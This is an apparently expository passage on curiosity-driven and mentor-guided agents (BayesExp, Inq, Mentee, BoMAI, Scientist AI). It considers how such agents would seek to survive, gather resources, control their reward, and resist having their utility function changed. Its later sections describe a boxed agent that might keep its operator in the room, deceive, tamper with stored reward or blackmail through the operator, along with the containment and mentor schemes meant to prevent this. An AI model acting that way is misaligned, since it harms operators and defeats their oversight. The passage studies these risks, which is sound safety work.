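Whether a machine would give up its curiosity depends on whether it values learning for its own sake. Lidayan and colleagues showed that an exploration bonus is a rough substitute for the value of information, and an agent that plans perfectly for an outside task doesn't need one. But a KL agent has no outside task. It would usually expect to learn less if it changed its utility function, so by its current standard the change would be a loss. Hibbard reached the same conclusion more generally, proving that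 under the usual assumptions agents would decline to change their utility functions. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a machine devoted to making titanium cubes would refuse to become one that pursued happiness, because there would be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, a pure knowledge-seeker would stay curious. Their prediction that a machine would give up its curiosity fits one that explores out of habit or as a means to something else.

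Curiosity might also never arise, because it is useful only in some circumstances. An animal's surroundings have to be unpredictable, but not so random that there is nothing to learn. The animal also needs a memory, some way to benefit from what it learns, and enough life left to make the effort worthwhile, which is why the young are more curious than the old. Many of these conditions need not apply to machines. A kitten has to play because it cannot inherit an adult cat's skills, whereas a robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network. Robots can also pool their experience and learn from recordings of people doing reckless things.

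A large group of robots could explore even if none of them were curious. Each robot would act on a different guess about the world until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the others would learn from the result. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, an agent that acted on randomly sampled hypotheses explored until it fell into a trap. A group that shares its memories could survive such a loss, which would be disastrous for an agent with only one life.

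These examples suggest that a finished machine could do without curiosity, but they don't show how developers would build one. A machine cannot plan its way to useful discoveries until it is good at planning. Until then, a curiosity reward gives it something to learn from when outside rewards are rare, and lets it improve through free play. On this view, powerful machines will have curiosity drives unless designers make an effort to leave them out.

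The game experiments support the claim that curiosity can help in training, but they do not establish that a curiosity drive remains after training. Language models also pose a problem for the default view, because they learn much of what they know from text that curious people wrote, without a curiosity reward of their own.

Theorems about knowledge-seekers cannot settle this part of the dispute, because they assume an agent whose aim is already fixed. Researchers could begin to test it by training one group of agents with a curiosity bonus and another without it, removing the bonus, and then offering both groups a choice between outside reward and information they could never use. If the first group kept giving up more reward for the information than the second, even after further training on the outside reward alone, its drive for information would have persisted after it stopped helping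 the agents earn reward.

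## Can information gain guide learning without producing these drives?

A potential-based bonus lets an agent explore without changing which behaviour is best for its task. Other designs separate curiosity from the agent's aim by using expected information gain only to decide when the agent explores. The rest of the time, the agent pursues an outside reward. Such an agent may still have motives to survive, gather resources and control its surroundings, depending on who picks the exploratory actions and what the reward encourages.

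### Exploring until little is left to learn

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter designed BayesExp, and Jan Leike later revised it. In Leike's version, which Cohen and colleagues describe, the agent compares the information it expects to gain with a threshold that falls over time. If the expected gain is above the threshold, the agent follows the KL agent's policy for a burst of steps. Otherwise it takes one step towards reward and compares again.

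If the agent's prior has finite entropy, it can make only a limited number of bursts at a given threshold. Suppose it starts with 10 bits of uncertainty and the threshold at step t is 1/√t bits. Every burst in the first million steps then has an expected gain of at least 0.001 bits, so the agent can make at most 10,000 of them on average. A burst ends once discounting has reduced the total weight of all later steps to the threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9, that takes at most 66 steps.

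| By step | Threshold (bits) | Most bursts, on average | Longest burst (steps) | Largest share of steps spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.001 | 10,000 | 66 | 66% |
| 100 million | 0.0001 | 100,000 | 88 | 8.8% |
| 10 billion | 0.00001 | 1,000,000 | 110 | 1.1% |

BayesExp never stops exploring for good, because smaller information gains are enough to trigger exploration as the threshold falls. But it spends a shrinking share of its time exploring, as long as the threshold doesn't fall too fast. During each burst of exploration it gives up reward for a whole horizon, so its shortfall keeps recurring and only the average shortfall over time shrinks to zero. This is why BayesExp is only weakly asymptotically optimal.

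Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, removed these lapses by leaving exploration to chance. Their agent, Inq, is short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner. For every length m, it finds the m-step plan that it expects to yield the most information, which they call an expedition. At each step it follows that plan with probability

ρ = min( 1/(m²(m + 1)), η · V )

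where V is the information it expects from the expedition and η is a constant. The agent can also continue an expedition that it could have begun a few steps earlier, with a probability set by the same formula. The first term keeps all these probabilities from adding up to more than 1. It limits a one-step expedition to a probability of 1/2 and a two-step expedition to 1/12 at each step. To finish a two-step expedition, Inq has to choose it twice in a row, which happens at most once in 144 attempts unless its other plans call for the same actions. Cohen and colleagues accept this inefficiency because an agent that committed itself to long expeditions would keep losing reward, as BayesExp does.

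Random timing is essential to the result, since Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. An agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t never stops exploring, although that probability approaches zero. On average, it explores about 14 times in the first million steps and about 7 more times in the next 999 million.

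But the timing of exploration also has to depend on what the agent could learn. Suppose a door opens only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. An agent that explores with probability 1/t would look through it on average once in its whole life, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Inq is more likely to look when it expects to see something informative.

Inq explores less as it learns because its prior falls slightly more steeply than the Solomonoff prior and so has finite entropy, which limits the total information it can expect to gain. If the chance of some expedition stayed above a fixed level forever, Inq would keep completing it and expecting at least a fixed amount of information each time, so its total expected gain would be infinite. The guarantee also requires a horizon that doesn't keep growing, because otherwise the agent could start to care about distant consequences faster than it learned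 to predict them.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* tested Inq, BayesExp and a Thompson sampling agent, which acts on randomly sampled hypotheses, in gridworlds where they searched for a single reward dispenser. Over 50 runs, all three did about equally well on a 10-by-10 grid. On a 20-by-20 grid, Inq matched BayesExp and beat the Thompson sampling agent, probably because all the agents planned only six steps ahead. When the Thompson sampling agent guessed that the dispenser was further away than that, it moved at random, while the other two still had a reason to visit new tiles.

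These agents explore less over time but keep seeking reward, so they have a reward-seeker's usual reasons to stay alive, gather resources and take control of the reward signal. Their exploration can also be more reckless than a pure KL agent's, because they value an expedition only for the information it yields before it ends. A patient KL agent with a long shelf of books to read would not open a hatch that offers 4 bits and a 10 percent risk of destruction. But opening the hatch is the best one-step expedition, because a page yields only 1 bit. With η at 1, the value used in the gridworlds, Inq would have at least an even chance of opening it on its first step. BayesExp would open it no later than the last step of a burst. This short-sightedness removes any motive to protect later learning, but it makes the destruction that the theorem predicts for such agents more likely to come early.

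### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Cohen and colleagues proposed Mentee as an alternative to agents that explore until they are destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee never picks exploratory actions itself. When the expected information gain is high enough, it hands control to a mentor (a person or another program) and observes what happens. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs.

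Mentee starts with two lists of hypotheses, one about its environment and one about how the mentor chooses actions. Everything it observes changes its beliefs about the environment, but it learns about the mentor only from the steps that the mentor controls. Its information gain is the change in both sets of beliefs. The probability of handing over control at a given step is

β = Σ over m, Σ over k < m of 1/(m²(m + 1)) · min( 1, (η/m) · V(m, k) )

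where V(m, k) is the information that the agent expected, k steps ago, to gain from m steps under the mentor. Including earlier estimates gives the agent some chance of staying with the mentor for all m steps, which it may need if the mentor is doing something that takes time. The first factors add up to 1, so β is an average of the terms that follow them. Suppose η is 0.1 and the agent expects 0.2 bits for each step under the mentor, whatever the length of the lesson. Every term is then 0.02, and the agent hands over control on 2 percent of its steps.

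The expected information gain shrinks with experience. For example, suppose an agent pulls a lever that pays out with an unknown probability, and at first considers every probability equally likely. A formula derived by Cohen and colleagues gives an expected gain of 0.28 bits for the first pull, and about 0.007 bits for the next pull after 100 with mixed results.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of Mentee deferring to the mentor approaches zero, and that in the limit Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same situation. The first result follows from the same limit on information as Inq's result. The second holds because an agent that no longer expects to learn anything from the mentor must be able to predict what the mentor's behaviour would lead to. It can also predict the results of its own behaviour, so if the mentor's were better, the agent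 would know this and adopt it.

Both results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the true environment and how the mentor actually acts, and that the agent's horizon doesn't keep growing. The mentor doesn't have to be good at the task, but designers have to trust the mentor not to cause the kind of disaster they fear. Cohen and colleagues suggest a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery.

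A designer could instead let the agent explore and have a person block dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues prefer this when the person can recognise the danger in time. But people often avoid a dangerous series of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent began it, which is why Cohen and colleagues argue for a mentor. An earlier design by Kosoy is stricter, allowing the agent to take an action only if it has seen the mentor take it in the same state. That rule works when there are finitely many states and they recur, but in an environment that never returns to the same state, the agent could never act on its own.

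Mentee's safer exploration comes with a weaker guarantee. Inq learns to do as well as anyone could from its situation, whereas Mentee may never discover a source of reward that its mentor never tries. Cohen and colleagues do not know of any agent that has a stronger guarantee than Mentee's in general environments and is not subject to their theorem about destruction.

The 2025 and 2026 designs described earlier also rely on mentors, but the 2025 agent asks for help when its situation is unfamiliar, whether or not it expects to learn much.

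### Mentee among the traps

Mentee was tested in the gridworld where BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent all fell into permanent traps. The dispensers were at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 on 75 percent of steps. The agents used a discount factor of 0.99 and sampled 1,200 futures before each move. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

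Mentee outperformed the other three agents and the mentor acting alone. It deferred on 6.7 percent of its steps, with a reported margin of 2.5 percentage points. The 20 runs all came from one random seed, though Cohen and colleagues found similar results with several other seeds. They set η to 0.1 after trying values from 0.01 to 10,000.

The mentor didn't know how to earn reward, so Mentee must have used what it saw on these walks to find its own way back to the dispensers. But the mentor had perfect knowledge of the only danger, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a mentor who knew about most traps but not all.

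Mentee's prior also deterred it from entering unvisited tiles. It made each tile equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. Entering an unvisited tile therefore meant at least a one in four chance of losing 30 at every step, against a similar chance of gaining less than 1. This was a terrible bet for an agent pursuing reward, so Mentee could keep to tiles it had seen to be safe. Mentee could not conclude that a tile was a trap because the mentor avoided it, since it treated its beliefs about the maze and about the mentor as independent. If its prior had made traps seem rare or mild, Mentee could have walked into one while looking for reward.

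The rule for deferring also has a drawback. Mentee could hand over control just because it couldn't yet predict the mentor's habits, even if they had no bearing on reward. It considered 15¹⁰⁰ ways the mentor might move around the grid, which amounts to about 391 bits of uncertainty about the mentor alone. Cohen and colleagues report that the chance of deferring fell slowly, and that Mentee was slow to return to a dispenser after the mentor had led it away.

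Mentee receives no reward for information, so it has no incentive to build a telescope or remove the pike from a lake just to learn. It also plans as if it will choose all its later actions itself, so it has no incentive to cause or prevent a lesson from its mentor. But because it seeks reward, it still has reasons to survive, gather resources and control its reward. Cohen and colleagues claim only that its exploration is safe, and warn that it could still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it learns the wrong thing from its experience. As Mentee becomes better than its mentor at earning reward, the mentor's good behaviour also becomes a less reliable guide to what Mentee will do.

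### An agent in a sealed room

Removing the remaining motives requires changing what the agent gets from its reward. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It acts by displaying text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives each action a reward between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens and all its remaining rewards are zero.

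BoMAI explores for whole episodes. In these episodes, a human mentor, separate from the operator, writes the texts. The probability of such an episode is η times the information BoMAI expects to gain from it, up to a maximum of 1. In all other episodes, BoMAI acts on the single hypothesis it considers most probable and maximises its reward for that episode alone.

As with Mentee, the proof limits how often BoMAI needs the mentor. The expected gain from an episode is at least the chance of exploring times the gain from exploring. Since the chance is proportional to the gain, the squares of the chances have a finite sum. With η at 0.1 and 100 bits of starting uncertainty, the agent would expect this sum to be at most 10, which allows at most 1,000 episodes with a 10 percent or greater chance of calling the mentor. This expectation is an average over all the worlds the agent considers possible.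 To get a limit for the real world, the proof divides by the weight that the agent initially gave to the true environment and mentor together. If this weight is one in a million, the limit rises to a billion episodes. Cohen and colleagues call the decline in exploration rapid, but they are referring to how fast the chance eventually falls, and the proof doesn't guarantee that it falls soon. Mentee's proof has the same weakness.

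The argument that BoMAI is unambitious, meaning that it does not seek power in the outside world, relies on the order of events. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room. By then the episode has ended and the operator has already given all the rewards BoMAI cares about, so taking over a power station, for example, could not raise them.

A real BoMAI would have to learn this from evidence, and it could reach the wrong conclusion. The computer stores each reward in its memory. One hypothesis is that BoMAI receives the reward the operator gives, and another is that it receives the number stored in memory. Both make the same predictions as long as nobody tampers with the memory. If BoMAI believed the second, it would have a reason to trick the operator into starting something outside that later changed the stored number.

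Cohen and colleagues try to exclude the second kind of hypothesis through the prior. Each hypothesis is a program with unlimited memory between episodes but only ℓ cells of memory for predicting events within an episode. Its starting weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is now a constant between 0 and 1. With β at 0.001, ten extra cells reduce the weight by a factor of 10³⁰. A program that must work out how the outside world will react to an action before it can predict the reward should need more cells than one that tracks only the room. According to the theorem, a designer can make β small enough that, with probability as close to 1 as desired, BoMAI will from some episode on always plan with a harmless hypothesis that tracks only the room.

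This result assumes that the true world is among the hypotheses, that nobody tampers with the computer, and that no information leaves the closed room. The remaining assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call Space Requirements, is that every sufficiently accurate but harmful hypothesis uses more memory than the true one.

Of these assumptions, Space Requirements seems the most doubtful for the ideal agent. To predict the rewards, a program must already model the operator, who knows a lot about the outside world. A harmful program might save memory by simplifying some detail of the room and use that memory for a crude model of events outside. The assumption rules this out for programs that are accurate enough, but nobody has proved it. Cohen and colleagues cite a public ranking of learning programs, in which the better-performing ones used more memory for larger environments. That supports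 the general idea that larger systems take more memory to model, but it is only weak evidence for the specific comparison that the theorem needs. A practical version of the agent would also violate the first assumption, because no computer could handle a list of hypotheses that included an exact model of the whole world.

The theorem also doesn't cover the period before BoMAI settles on harmless hypotheses. For this period, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn that it gets no more reward once the door opens well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Mentors could teach it this early on by opening the door.

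If the theorem's assumptions hold, BoMAI eventually has no motive to survive beyond the current episode or to gather resources outside the room. Information gain doesn't create these motives either, because what the agent could learn in later episodes doesn't count towards its present reward. But it still has reasons to seek control inside the room. For example, if it earns 0.8 per step and the operator wants to leave with 40 steps to go, it would lose 32 units of reward, so it has a reason to keep the operator there. It also has a reason to give convincing answers, whether or not they are correct.

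Cohen and colleagues consider deception tolerable because people who discover a bad answer can try again. In later episodes, a team could ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own proposal and get better at judging its proposals over time. They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI might threaten to cause damage in the outside world unless it received a high reward, and it would have no reason to prevent the damage afterwards. They reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. This works only if operators can tell which of their later actions would help carry out the threat, and an operator who had unknowingly received harmful instructions might not be able to.

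### Estimating probabilities without choosing the data

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 to remove the reward as well. Their Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, has one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. It is meant to explain the world without acting in it. Its estimates would improve with more data, but it would get no reward for finding more.

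A system that worked as intended would have none of the three motives, because it would not choose its answers for their effects. Training could undermine this if developers rewarded the system for forecasts that later came true, because it could then do well by giving forecasts that caused people to make them true. Training it only on data that its answers cannot influence would remove that advantage. Users could also bring the motives back by connecting the system to a program that chooses actions based on its forecasts.

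The drawback is that the system has to learn from whatever data it receives. Suppose a dial has 1,000 settings and a lamp lights at every setting from some unknown point upwards. An agent that chooses its own tests can halve the range each time and find the point in about 10 tests. If the settings arrive at random, the system has to see both the lowest setting that lights the lamp and the one just below it, which takes about 1,500 tests on average. If all the data came from undisturbed lakes, some questions would never be settled, such as whether pike keep the water clear.

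People could recover much of this loss by asking the system which experiment would be most informative and then deciding whether to run it. The system would report the expected information gain, and people could weigh it against drawbacks that a knowledge-seeker ignores. This would protect them only as long as they kept weighing those drawbacks. If they always ran the experiment with the highest expected gain, they and the system together would make the same choices as a KL agent that plans one experiment ahead, and would remove the pike from the lake as soon as no other experiment was expected to reveal more.
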